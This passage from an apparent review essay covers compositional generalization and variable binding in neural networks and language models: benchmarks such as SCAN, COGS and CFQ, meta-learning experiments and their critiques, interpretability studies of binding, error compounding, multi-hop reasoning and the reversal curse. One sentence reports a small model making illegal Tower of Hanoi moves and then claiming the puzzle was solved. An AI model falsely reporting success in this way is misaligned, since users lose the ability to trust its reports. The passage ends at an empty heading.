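CFQ, a later question set, requires a network to turn English questions about films and people into database queries. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2024) explains that CFQ keeps the basic elements about equally common in training and test while making their combinations as different as possible. A network might train on questions about who directed one film and who edited another, then face a question about someone who did both. Unfamiliar words are therefore unlikely to explain its failures. When Keysers and colleagues introduced CFQ in 2020, the networks they tested got fewer than a fifth of the questions right on the hardest splits.

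COGS, which Kim and Linzen published the same year, requires a network to translate sentences into logical formulas:

A balloon was drawn by Emma → balloon(x₁) AND draw.theme(x₃, x₁) AND draw.agent(x₃, Emma)

Here x₁ is the balloon and x₃ is the act of drawing, in which Emma draws the balloon.

Most of the 21 tests in COGS measure lexical generalization, the ability to use a known word in a familiar structure where it has not appeared before. For example, a network that has seen "hedgehog" only as a subject may have to handle it as an object. Three of the tests require structural generalization, the ability to build a structure that never occurred in training. A network that has seen "the cup on the table" might have to handle "the cup on the table in the kitchen of the house". Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers are nearly perfect at lexical generalization on such tests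 and fail almost completely at structural generalization.

Part of that failure came from the notation. The numbers in a COGS formula are positions in the sentence, counting from zero, so "balloon" gets x₁ and "drawn" gets x₃. In the training sentences, phrases like "on the table" modified only objects, which usually come late, so a network could learn to associate such phrases with high numbers. That association fails on "The cake on the table burned", where the phrase comes early. According to Millière and Buckner, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that standard transformers did significantly better when such coincidences were removed from the training data, even though the meanings stayed the same. The original scores therefore measured how well the networks numbered words as well as how well they combined meanings.

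### Prompts that break the problem down

In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google tested a version of GPT-3 on SCAN without training it on the commands. They used least-to-most prompting, in which the prompt contains examples of splitting a long command into shorter ones, answering the shortest first and using each answer in the next. For "look around right thrice and walk twice", the model first translates "look around right", then repeats the result three times, then adds the translation of "walk twice".

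With 14 examples, the model scored at least 99% on every version of the test, including the one with longer sequences. Ordinary step-by-step prompting, which asks for intermediate steps without splitting the command this way, scored 16% on that version. Drozdov and colleagues then adapted the method to questions and sentences with more complicated grammar. Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write in *Compositional-ARC* that the adapted method came close to the best scores of the time on CFQ and COGS.

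SCAN had been online for years by then, so the model could have seen some of the answers, but memorized answers would also have helped with ordinary prompting, which failed. A more serious reservation is that the researchers told the model how to break down the commands, which is arguably the hard part of the task. The result still shows that a network trained on ordinary text and code could follow the rules from a few demonstrations, without a symbolic module. Developers have since used post-training to teach models to split problems up without being shown how, so the early SCAN and CFQ scores are now mostly of historical interest.

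### Practice on a hundred thousand languages

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) gave a network practice at learning new languages. They called the method meta-learning for compositionality and presented it as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

Each round of training used a new, randomly generated language with four words for colours and three words for ways of arranging them. The words changed meaning between rounds, so memorizing what "dax" meant was useless. In each round, the network received up to 14 worked examples and had to answer queries about the same language. It also practised reproducing the answers to the worked examples. The network was a standard transformer with only 1.4 million weights, and it trained on 100,000 of these languages. Its weights stayed fixed during the test, so it had to learn the new language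 entirely from the examples it was given.

The test language worked like this:

dax = RED, wif = GREEN, lug = BLUE
x fep = x x x
x blicket y = x y x
x kiki y = y x

In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", "wif blicket dax" gives GREEN RED GREEN and "lug" gives BLUE. The word "kiki" means that the part after it goes first, so the answer is BLUE GREEN RED GREEN.

Lake and Baroni gave the same task to 25 people, who could see the worked examples throughout. They answered correctly 80.7% of the time. The best of ten trained networks was right every time when it always gave its most probable answer, and 82.4% of the time when it picked answers at random according to their probabilities. On queries that needed longer answers than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%.

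In 24.4% of their errors, people gave one colour for each word, as if "fep" were the name of a colour. They also tended to keep colours in the order of the words, answering "dax kiki lug" with RED BLUE. The network made both kinds of mistake, and the first accounted for 56.3% of its errors.

This resemblance is less impressive than it sounds, because Lake and Baroni had trained the network to make such mistakes. They replaced some of the correct answers in its training data with typical human errors, about as often as people made them. A symbolic program given the rules and the same biases predicted people's answers about equally well. The network had a clearer advantage in a second experiment, in which 29 people guessed the meanings of seven made-up instructions without seeing any examples. After training on some people's guesses, it predicted the others' guesses better than the symbolic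 program did. That is evidence that networks are flexible models of human behaviour, but it doesn't show that people acquire their habits the way the network did.

A version of the method also did very well on some of the older tests. In the "jump" test, a standard transformer without the extra practice got 99.27% of the commands wrong, and the new version got 0.22% wrong. Its error rate on lexical generalization in COGS was 0.87%. But it got every item wrong on the three structural tests in COGS and on SCAN's longer sequences. Lake and Baroni acknowledged this limit and concluded that the method works when a new task resembles the practice tasks. They argued that longer and more complex sentences test productivity, which they distinguished from systematicity.

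### Small changes to the test

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) kept the test language and its worked examples and changed only the queries. They used the version of the network trained on correct answers without the human errors. They generated 100 queries at random and tried each one with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

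In one case, with the commands translated into English words, the network could handle "blue surround blue after blue thrice" but often failed on "red surround blue after blue thrice". The correct answer to the second is BLUE BLUE BLUE RED BLUE RED, and the network gave answers of that form only 46% of the time. Another 24% fit a different way of grouping the words, and the remaining 30% fit no reasonable reading. Its accuracy also depended on which colour word had appeared only by itself in the examples. It was 62% for green and 16% for yellow, though a person who understood the rules would have no reason to find yellow harder.

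Lake suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas that the network might be having trouble with one particular order of the worked examples. Shuffling them raised the share of correct answers from 46% to 64%. But, as Goodale and Mascarenhas replied, depending on the order of the examples is itself unsystematic.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed what one of the words meant. In training, a rule could produce between two and eight colours. The network could learn a new word for repeating something three times, but not one for repeating it nine times or for leaving it as it was. When they trained new networks without any rules that produced four colours, these could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although their training had included rules that produced three and five colours.

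In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), Woydt, Wüst and colleagues examined the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check the network during training. In 179 of them, the combination of rules had already occurred in training with different words and colours. High scores on these languages therefore show mainly that the network can attach new words to familiar rules. On its worst language, the network got 41% of answers right, largely because it confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice". The only example with the word for "twice" also contained the word for "thrice", so the network had to work out the difference, but a person would at least suspect that the two words had different meanings.

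Lake and Baroni could say that some of these tests went beyond what the network had practised, but that is harder to say about an experiment from November 2026. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) used two rules of familiar kinds, one that reverses the order of its parts and one that keeps it. They gave their own copy of the network examples of both rules, including examples of the two together, and then asked it to apply the two alternately, for three applications in total. In one arrangement it got every such query wrong, usually giving the answer that results from applying the reversing rule three times. When they asked for the inner part separately, then gave it the correct result and asked for the outer part, it got both right 98.8% of the time.

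This is the most damaging of these results. The network could do each part of the query, and none of it was too long or unfamiliar, but the network could not use the result of one part in the next, at least when it had to answer in a single attempt without producing intermediate steps. Willkomm and colleagues found the same pattern in a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had released, so the failure was not due to a fault in their own copy.

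### Combining changes to shapes

Mondorf and colleagues extended meta-learning from words to visual puzzles in Compositional-ARC, which uses 10-by-10 grids of coloured cells. In one puzzle, L-shaped objects move down a cell, green objects flip over, and any object that shares the grid with a certain grey shape grows upwards. The worked examples show each change alone and each pair of changes together. The test uses an object to which all three apply, such as a green L on a grid with the grey shape.

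The researchers trained a network with 5.7 million weights on tens of thousands of these puzzles, then tested it on sets of three changes that had not appeared together in its training. They also tested language models, giving them the grids as rows of numbers. In an easier version of the test, the examples showed all three changes combined.

| System | Examples show the full combination | Examples show only parts and pairs |
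|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30% | 3% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 64% | 0.5% |
| 2024 ARC Prize winner | 96% | 0.7% |
| The same, after training on the test's examples | not tested | 78% |
| Small network with meta-learning | 99.9% | 78% |

The small network averaged 87% on the harder version across four divisions of the puzzles. Its average fell to 21% when the researchers removed the pairs from its examples and left only the single changes. So it had learned to get from pairs to triples, which is a real but modest kind of recombination.

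GPT-4o and Gemini did so badly on the easier version that much of their trouble probably came from reading and writing grids as numbers. The drop for o3-mini, from 64% to 0.5%, is better evidence of a problem with combining changes, and in more than 30% of its errors it made only one of the three changes. But the scores in the table are a poor guide to what language models can do now, because all of these language models date from early 2025 or before, and Mondorf and colleagues ran o3-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money. More computing can make a large difference on puzzles like these. In December 2024, the organizers of the ARC Prize reported that a preview of o3, a larger model, had solved 76% of hidden puzzles from the test that inspired Compositional-ARC, and 88% when it used far more computing on each.

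### Whom to compare the networks with

Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of people's systematic competence. Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that a model could match people's scores perfectly without providing one.

Critics are right about the original challenge, but perfect rule-following is the wrong standard for judging whether machines fall short of human level. The people in Lake and Baroni's experiment got nearly a fifth of the answers wrong, even with the examples in front of them. If compositionality required perfect scores, most people wouldn't qualify either. To compare machines with people, we need to give both the same test.

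Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that nobody has yet tested people on most of the critics' variations, as do Willkomm and colleagues. Some of the results are easy to guess. Almost anyone who can learn words for "three times" and "five times" can learn one for "four times", so the network's failure there is surely a failure by human standards. I am less confident about the alternating rules, if only because the correct answer depends on which rule takes priority, and people could easily lose track of that without pencil and paper.

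Differences in practice also complicate the comparison between the network and the people. The network had been trained on 100,000 languages of exactly the kind in the test, while the people had presumably never seen such a puzzle. But the people had spent decades using a real language, and the network had been trained only on these puzzle languages. Lake and Baroni suggest that children may also become systematic through practice, though they do not claim that children practise in anything like this way.

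### From toy languages to real ones

The meta-learning results refute the strong claim that a standard network with no built-in rules or variables cannot learn a word from a single example and use it correctly in combinations it has never seen. They are much weaker evidence about general ability. The 2023 network had a vocabulary of eight words and six colours and could not have processed a ninth word. Its languages had no idioms or ambiguous words, and using them required no knowledge of any subject.

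Its failures are just as hard to generalize from. If a network has only ever produced up to eight colours, nothing in its training has required it to produce nine, whereas any current chatbot can write "blue" nine times. Even so, broad training did not immediately make language models good at such puzzles. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that GPT-4 got only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, while people got 81%.

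Variety in training matters a great deal, and this finding may carry over to larger models. Mondorf and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Wold and colleagues, who used a modified SCAN and found that networks generalized better when the verbs in their training data appeared more evenly and in more contexts. In the same year, Chang and colleagues argued that transformers mostly recombine by swapping one fragment for another that has appeared in the same contexts. They found that for tasks that chain several facts together, the data needed grows at least with the square of the number of parts, and a larger network hardly helps.

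If that is right, language models should recombine words well in ordinary English, where nearly every common word appears in a vast range of contexts, and less well where examples are sparse. A 2025 study of Turkish and Finnish by Ismayilzada and colleagues fits this prediction. Both languages build long words by adding one ending after another, and the models had trouble when the chain of endings was long or the root was invented. A Turkish speaker who learns a new noun can add the usual endings to it straight away. These were also older models, but the test is useful because it applies the "dax" problem to systems that already know a real language.

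## How networks attach values to roles

Anyone who reads "Jerry has the cup and Paul has the key" can say who has the cup. A list of the people and things mentioned isn't enough to answer that, because "Jerry has the key and Paul has the cup" gives the same list. The reader also has to keep track of who has which object, which requires variable binding.

A conventional computer can attach values to roles using memory addresses. A program reserves one location for what Jerry has and another for what Paul has, then writes CUP in the first and KEY in the second. To answer a question about Jerry, it reads Jerry's location. The same instructions would work if Jerry had a book, because they refer to the location rather than its contents. Russin and colleagues count variable binding among the basic design features that classical systems have and standard neural networks lack.

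A network's weights stay fixed while it reads a prompt. They may store the fact that Paris is in France, but not that Jerry has the cup, which the model learns only from the prompt. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) points out that the link between Jerry and the cup must therefore be somewhere in the model's activations, the vectors it computes as it processes the text.

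### Tags for things that belong together

Feng and Steinhardt gave language models short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one, then asked which city Bob lives in. They suspected that a model marks each pair by adding a tag, itself a vector, to the vectors of both members. For the cup and the key, this would give

Jerry + tag 1, cup + tag 1
Paul + tag 2, key + tag 2

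To say what Jerry has, the model would find the object whose tag matches his. (The tag on a person and the tag on an object are really two different vectors that work as a pair.)

Nobody can read a tag directly, because the model has already added it to something else. But the difference between two tags is easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the vectors for the second country over many texts and subtracted the average for the first country, so that the particular countries cancelled out:

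(average country + tag 2) − (average country + tag 1) = tag 2 − tag 1

Adding this difference to the vector for France should give France the second tag, and subtracting it from the vector for Thailand should give Thailand the first. The model should then answer that Alice lives in Bangkok, although this contradicts the text. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B, a full language model, chose the answer that fit the text.

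| Tags swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets of tags keeps the right partners matched, and the model answered correctly again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. These interventions are strong evidence that the model was using the tags, since it is hard to see why else two swaps that each reversed the answers would cancel out.

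The tags also carried over between tasks. In texts with three pairs, the model was right 88% of the time with tags estimated from the capitals task, 80% with tags from a task about fruit and 71% with tags from one about coloured shapes. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model in the two families they tested, though they found a different method in one question-answering task.

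A test with two or three pairs is easy. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to 20 and found that models combine several ways of looking up an answer. Suppose one text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the model's activity at the end of the second text into its processing of the first. The model should then answer "jam" if that activity meant "the second pair", "ale" if it meant "whatever goes with Ann", and "pie" if it pointed directly to pie.

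All three kinds of lookup appeared in nine full language models with between 2 and 72 billion weights. In a small model given 20 pairs, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. There the positional signal blurred across neighbouring pairs, and the model relied more on the other two methods. These models are more like a person recalling a long shopping list, who tends to remember the start and end best, than like a computer, whose tenth memory location is as reliable as its first.

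### Learning to follow a chain

In these experiments, the models had already learned to bind. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, watched a network acquire the ability. They trained a toy transformer, with 37.8 million weights, on short programs that ended by asking for the value of a variable:

b = 8
q = b
z = q
z is ?

The answer is 8. The actual programs had 16 assignments, many of them irrelevant, and the network had to follow up to four steps.

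At first the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and it answered correctly about 12% of the time. Its accuracy jumped to 56% when it began giving the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut worked surprisingly well because long chains tended to start near the top. Much later in training, accuracy jumped again and eventually passed 99.9% on programs the network had not seen.

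To see how the trained network did this, Wu and colleagues ran it on a second program that differed only in its starting number, say 3 instead of 8. They copied the activity from one place in that run into the same place in the original run. If the answer changed to 3, that place had been carrying the number. By repeating this test at many places, they found that the number moved in successive layers from the "8" to the "b" on the second line, then to the "q" on the third, and finally to the question. One attention head, which is one of several attention mechanisms that run in parallel in a layer, handled both the second and third steps, as one would expect if the network used a general procedure rather than a separate one for each step.

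They also trained probes to find which parts of the vectors held numbers and which held variable names. Swapping only those parts had the predicted effect 92% of the time for numbers and 87% for names, so the network was using the information the probes found.

But the network kept using its shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, it still largely sent the number straight to the end, and it used the chain-following mechanism only when the shortcut would have failed. The explanation is also incomplete, because the researchers could not trace the number past the second step in the four-step programs.

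### Patterns that work for any word

Binding also lets people apply a rule to words they have never seen it used with. After "cat moon cat" and "tree sock tree", most people would complete "lamp fish" with "lamp". Marcus used the same kind of pattern with infants. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested Llama3-70B, a full language model, on patterns made from random words, so that knowing which words usually go together was no help. After two examples it was right 95% of the time. They describe its method in three stages:

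1. **Abstraction.** In early layers, some heads connect the last word of each example to the earlier word that it repeats. They pass on mainly that word's position in the example, not the word itself. The second "cat" becomes something like "the first item again", or A for short.
2. **Rule induction.** In middle layers, other heads use the sequence of As and Bs in the examples to predict that the next item will be an A.
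3. **Retrieval.** In later layers, a third group finds what A stands for in the unfinished example and produces "lamp".

To test the first stage, the researchers compared prompts in which the same word played different roles, such as "cat moon cat" and "moon cat cat". Copying the activity at the final "cat" from one prompt into the other shifted the model towards the answer for the pattern it was copied from. Since the word was the same in both, the activity must have carried its role. When the researchers disabled the heads they had identified, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. They had to disable nearly all the other heads to get the same result.

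This is causal evidence from a full language model, but only from one model and one simple task. The variables were not perfectly abstract, because the heads in the first two stages also passed on some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why models reason better about some subjects than others, as people do on Wason's card task.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained toy networks from scratch on the same patterns. They replaced the internal representation of one pattern with that of the other and counted how often the answer changed to match. It never did with a vocabulary of 50 words, but nearly always did with 500 or more. The small-vocabulary networks had first found a statistical solution, and developed the more abstract one only after much further training.

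The design of the network mattered much less than the variety of its training. Even a plain network without attention passed the swapping test every time when the vocabulary was large, though it took about twice as long as a transformer to learn. With 10,000 words, it also succeeded when words that had played only one role in training switched to the other. Marcus's copying network failed at a similar task, in which a digit that had always been 0 became 1. His prediction was right for that network, trained on a handful of examples, but not for simple networks in general.

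Li and Webb's transformers also show that similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms. They developed only the first of the three stages. Instead of the other two, they applied the rule by gradually rotating their vectors until the right word was in the part that determines the output.

### One procedure from start to finish

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, worked out nearly the whole procedure by which a tiny transformer solves puzzles like those of Lake and Baroni. The network had only four layers and got 98% of new puzzles right. Here is a simple one:

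A = red, B = blue, C = green, D = pink
C S D = pink green
B S A = ?

The worked example shows that S reverses the order, so the answer is "red blue". The network finds it by matching positions:

1. Each letter in the definitions picks up its position in the question. A is third and B is first.
2. Each colour takes on the position of its letter, so red is marked "third" and blue "first".
3. Each colour in the worked example picks up the position of its letter on the left-hand side. Pink is marked "third", because D is third, and green is marked "first".
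4. To write the first word of the answer, the network takes the mark on the first colour in the worked example, which is "third".
5. It then writes the colour that has the same mark from the question, which is red. The same steps give blue for the second word.

No step depends on which colours are involved, and the network takes the meaning of S from the example, not from its weights. The evidence is again causal. Disabling the relevant heads removed the position marks, and swapping the marks for A and B moved the final head's attention from red to blue. But the swap did not fully control the network's output, because several heads did overlapping work. Tang and colleagues leave open whether larger models contain similar circuits.

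A procedure like this might also explain why similar networks fail on some longer puzzles, since a network that has never needed a mark for "ninth" may not have one.

### When the combination depends on the content

In Feng and Steinhardt's task, any person can live in any country, so the items are interchangeable. Ordinary words are less interchangeable, because the meaning of some adjectives depends on the noun they modify. For example, a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.

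In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested 12 fairly small language models on inferences like these, and on others such as whether an alleged thief is a thief and whether a turncoat is a kind of coat. Probes could predict the right answers to the first two kinds of question from the models' internal activity better than chance, but the models' own answers were erratic. On the test that included alleged thieves, one model scored 78 out of 100, a version trained to follow instructions scored 21, and a larger version scored 13. Dhar and colleagues concluded that models reliably form compositional representations but do not reliably turn them into correct answers.

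Both halves of this conclusion are open to doubt. On the elephant test, five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33, the score a model would get by giving every question the same answer if "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. Those models may have had trouble with the form of the question rather than its content. The probes are also weak evidence of composition, because a probe might succeed by detecting the word "alleged" even if the model had not combined it with "thief". Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not causally test whether the models used the information.

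*Non-linear relational composition in large language models* (McCoy, Webb and Leshinskaya, 2025) gives better reason to think that networks combine meanings in ways that depend on the content. Earlier research had found that a single linear operation can often approximate how a model retrieves a relation, such as that between a fruit and its colour, though not equally well for everything. The researchers found that a relation carried over better to new cases when the things involved were similar in meaning and when the model retrieved the original fact accurately. A symbolic rule for "the colour of x" would treat a banana and a fire engine alike. People don't combine meanings uniformly either. "Red" suggests one colour before "hair" and another before "wine", and the researchers note that people's judgements of such phrases show similar interactions.

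### Symbols or something close to them

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks either fail to explain systematic thought or merely implement a symbol system. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) describe a range of possibilities. At one end, networks implement traditional symbol systems, and at the other they work so differently that psychologists should drop symbols altogether. They expect the answer to be somewhere in between.

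Griffiths and colleagues base their own proposal on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a mind has to solve and the steps by which it solves it. Similarly, aerodynamics explains why wings produce lift, while an account of feathers and muscles explains how a bird flies. Griffiths and colleagues think symbols are valuable for describing the problem. For instance, a grammar specifies which sentences a speaker has to be able to understand. But they think neural networks are an increasingly good account of the steps, because the main evidence for symbols in the human mind was what people can do, such as combining ideas and learning quickly, and networks without built-in symbols now do similar things.

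This argument works only if the networks have not developed symbols of their own. If they have, their success is no evidence against symbols in people. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that defenders of symbols could make their case by showing that networks implement symbolic systems to produce these behaviours.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, come close to making that case. They tried to reproduce networks' vectors with Smolensky's tensor products, in which each word's vector is multiplied by a vector for its role. In small networks and in seven language models, replacing the network's representation with the formula's output changed the network's behaviour little or not at all. In one language model, they changed the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" to the role of describing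 the object, and the model then behaved as if the lawyer were clever. The formula also worked for words in roles that the researchers had left out when fitting it, so it is unlikely that it matched the data only because it was flexible.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that symbolic structure is important for intelligence, since networks develop it without anyone building it in. Yang and colleagues see their results as support for Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that human-like thought needs some kind of symbol processing, but not for the claim that it has to be innate. The two camps overlap, since R. Thomas McCoy and Taylor Webb, who worked on these studies, also co-wrote the paper by Griffiths and colleagues.

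Millière and Buckner consider it unsettled whether such mechanisms amount to a classical architecture. On the evidence so far, the mechanisms seem to approximate one. The voltages in an ordinary computer also vary continuously, but its circuits push each one back towards 0 or 1, so small errors don't build up. Language models seem to have no correction this strict. Feng and Steinhardt found that vectors between two tags can also serve as tags, and that a model confuses two pairs when their tags are too similar. Models represent positions less distinctly in long lists, and their abstract variables keep traces of particular words. Griffiths and colleagues note that the circuits researchers have found often break when the wording changes slightly.

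Networks can learn to bind values to roles without designers building the ability in, so the lack of built-in symbols is not by itself a barrier to human-level AI. The difference between implementing symbols and approximating them matters mainly for reliability. A true symbol system with enough memory would track forty people and their possessions as accurately as two, while a network that links people to possessions with imprecise tags may do very well with two people but start mixing people up as the list grows.

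## Reasoning that combines many steps

A network that is slightly unreliable at a single operation can fail nearly every time at a task that chains hundreds of them. Some critics have based a version of the capability claim on this. They think language models succeed by matching problems to familiar patterns and will fail when they have to combine many operations in an unfamiliar way.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues developed this claim in detail in *Faith and Fate* (2023). They proposed that a model solves a long problem by recognizing pieces of the problem from its training data, without learning the general procedure. They also argued that an early mistake causes errors in every step that depends on it, so accuracy should fall quickly as problems get longer.

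### How errors build up

If a system gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets n steps in a row right with probability pⁿ. For 100 steps,

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37
0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

If errors are independent and any one of them makes the task fail, a system that is right 99% of the time at each step finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. A system that is right 99.9% of the time at each step finishes it about 90% of the time, but its chance also drops to about 37% over 1,000 steps.

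Real errors are often not independent. A child who hasn't understood carrying gets nearly every long addition wrong, while one who has gets most of them right. If a system's 1% error rate came entirely from one problem in a hundred that it got wrong from start to finish, it would still solve the other 99, however many steps they had.

The calculation also assumes that the system never corrects a mistake. Dziri and colleagues did allow for a small chance of recovery in their proof. Let ε be the chance of going wrong at any step, and c the chance of getting back on track at the next step after going wrong. The chance of being on track after n steps is then

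sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

As n grows, the chance of being on track approaches c / (c + ε). Dziri and colleagues assumed that c is much smaller than ε, because they pictured a model that could return to the right answer only by luck. The chance of success on long tasks is then close to zero. But if the system has an even chance of noticing and repairing a mistake at each step (c = 0.5) and ε = 0.01, the chance of being on track settles at about 98%, no matter how long the task is.

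Some models do behave as Dziri and colleagues assumed. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Seven disks take 127 moves. Qwen3-4B, a small model, made 22 correct moves and then put a disk on a smaller one. It listed illegal moves for another 40 steps, then wrote that all the disks had reached the right peg.

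Even imperfect checking can help a great deal. Suppose a system gets 1% of its steps wrong, but a check catches 99% of those mistakes, never rejects a correct step, and makes the system try again after each rejection. Only about one accepted step in 10,000 is then wrong, and the system completes 100 steps correctly about 99% of the time. If the check catches every mistake, compounding errors don't limit the number of steps, provided the system can eventually find each correct step.

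### Long multiplication and logic puzzles

Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, a type of logic puzzle and a number-selection problem. In the logic puzzle, the solver uses clues to work out, say, who lives in which house and owns which pet. In the number-selection problem, the solver picks numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible and no two are next to each other in the list. For example, the best choice from 3, 5, 4, 1 is 3 and 4. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right and ChatGPT got 55%. On all three tasks, accuracy fell towards zero as the problems got larger.

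To test whether the models had just lacked training examples, the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect at new problems of the sizes it was trained on, but failed at larger ones. Training it on the full working as well as the answers didn't fix this, nor did training it for much longer, including one run that cost $50,000.

The trained model's intermediate steps also suggested that it had not learned a general method of multiplication. When it multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size it had not been trained on, 82% of its correct answers came with at least one error in the steps. Someone following the method would rarely reach the right answer after making an error. The models had also learned shortcuts, such as using only the last digits of two numbers to find the last digit of their product.

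This is good evidence that those models relied heavily on familiar patterns, but much weaker evidence that transformers may be inherently limited at such tasks, as the researchers suggested. In 2024, Yuntian Deng, Stuart Shieber and Yejin Choi, who had also worked on *Faith and Fate*, trained the smallest version of GPT-2 to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing out the intermediate steps. They first trained it with all the steps included, then gradually removed them. The model was tiny compared with GPT-3, so GPT-3 had lacked a suitable way of learning. However, the smaller model was trained on numbers of that length, so its success doesn't show that it could multiply longer ones.

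### Combining two facts

Models can also fail at short chains of reasoning when they have to answer immediately. The question "What element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" requires only two facts, that Nikola Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. A model might know both and still answer incorrectly.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) trained models on made-up facts to rule out memorized answers. A model might learn, for example, that Zora is married to Milo and that Milo was born in Oslo. The models recalled each fact perfectly, but they did no better than chance when they had to combine two facts without writing anything down first.

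Newer models are better at combining facts they learned in their original training. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions that chained two, three or four facts and required an immediate answer.

| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered a question that asks on what day of the month a certain Nobel laureate was born. The laureate is the person who won the Literature prize in the year given by adding the atomic number of lanthanum to 1900. Lanthanum is element 57, Albert Camus won in 1957, and he was born on the 7th. On questions that required combining four facts, every model did about as badly as guessing.

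The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. This filler contains no information about the question, but it gives the model more tokens to compute over. Without the filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Gemini's scores are somewhat uncertain because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt counted an answer as wrong if the model returned any reasoning with it, but the model may sometimes have reasoned without returning the reasoning.

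These results refute a prediction Leo Gao made in January 2023, that future models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written reasoning. His test was whether a model could, by 2026, add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave the right answer, 168, in all 128 attempts. Gao's harder question asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini gave the correct answer, lead, 80% of the time with filler, while Opus 4.5 never got it right.

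The remaining difficulty seems to come largely from recalling facts while chaining them. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 solved all chains of two and three and more than 75% of chains of four. A plausible explanation is that each layer of a transformer has its own weights. If the model finds Tesla's age only in a late layer, the layers that store the names of the elements may have already run.

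### Facts that work in one direction

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that a model that learns "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A", which they called the reversal curse. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

This is not a direct failure of systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's main sense, which concerns the thoughts a mind can have. GPT-4 can process both "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" and "Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son", and models can usually infer one from the other when it is in the prompt. They have trouble when the fact is stored in their weights, because training on a sentence makes its later words more probable after its earlier ones but doesn't have to strengthen the opposite link. People have a mild form of the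 same problem, since almost everyone recites the alphabet more slowly backwards. Models still fall short of people here, because a person who has just learned the name of Tom Cruise's mother can say both who his mother is and who her son is.

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) suggests two causes. A network may represent a person differently when it reads the name as a subject and when it has to predict the name as an object, so what it learns about the person in one role does not carry over to the other. Its representations of different things may also be tangled together. Networks designed to avoid these problems did well at reversal, but they were designed for this one task, and the researchers had to tell them where each sentence mentioned the things it was about. The paper describes the underlying problems as "far from being resolved".

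The reversal curse is less serious in practice than it sounds, because most well-known facts appear in the training text in both directions, and a model that can search the web can look up the rest. It is more worrying for a system that must draw new conclusions from all its training text, because the system may never connect two related facts.

### What written steps change

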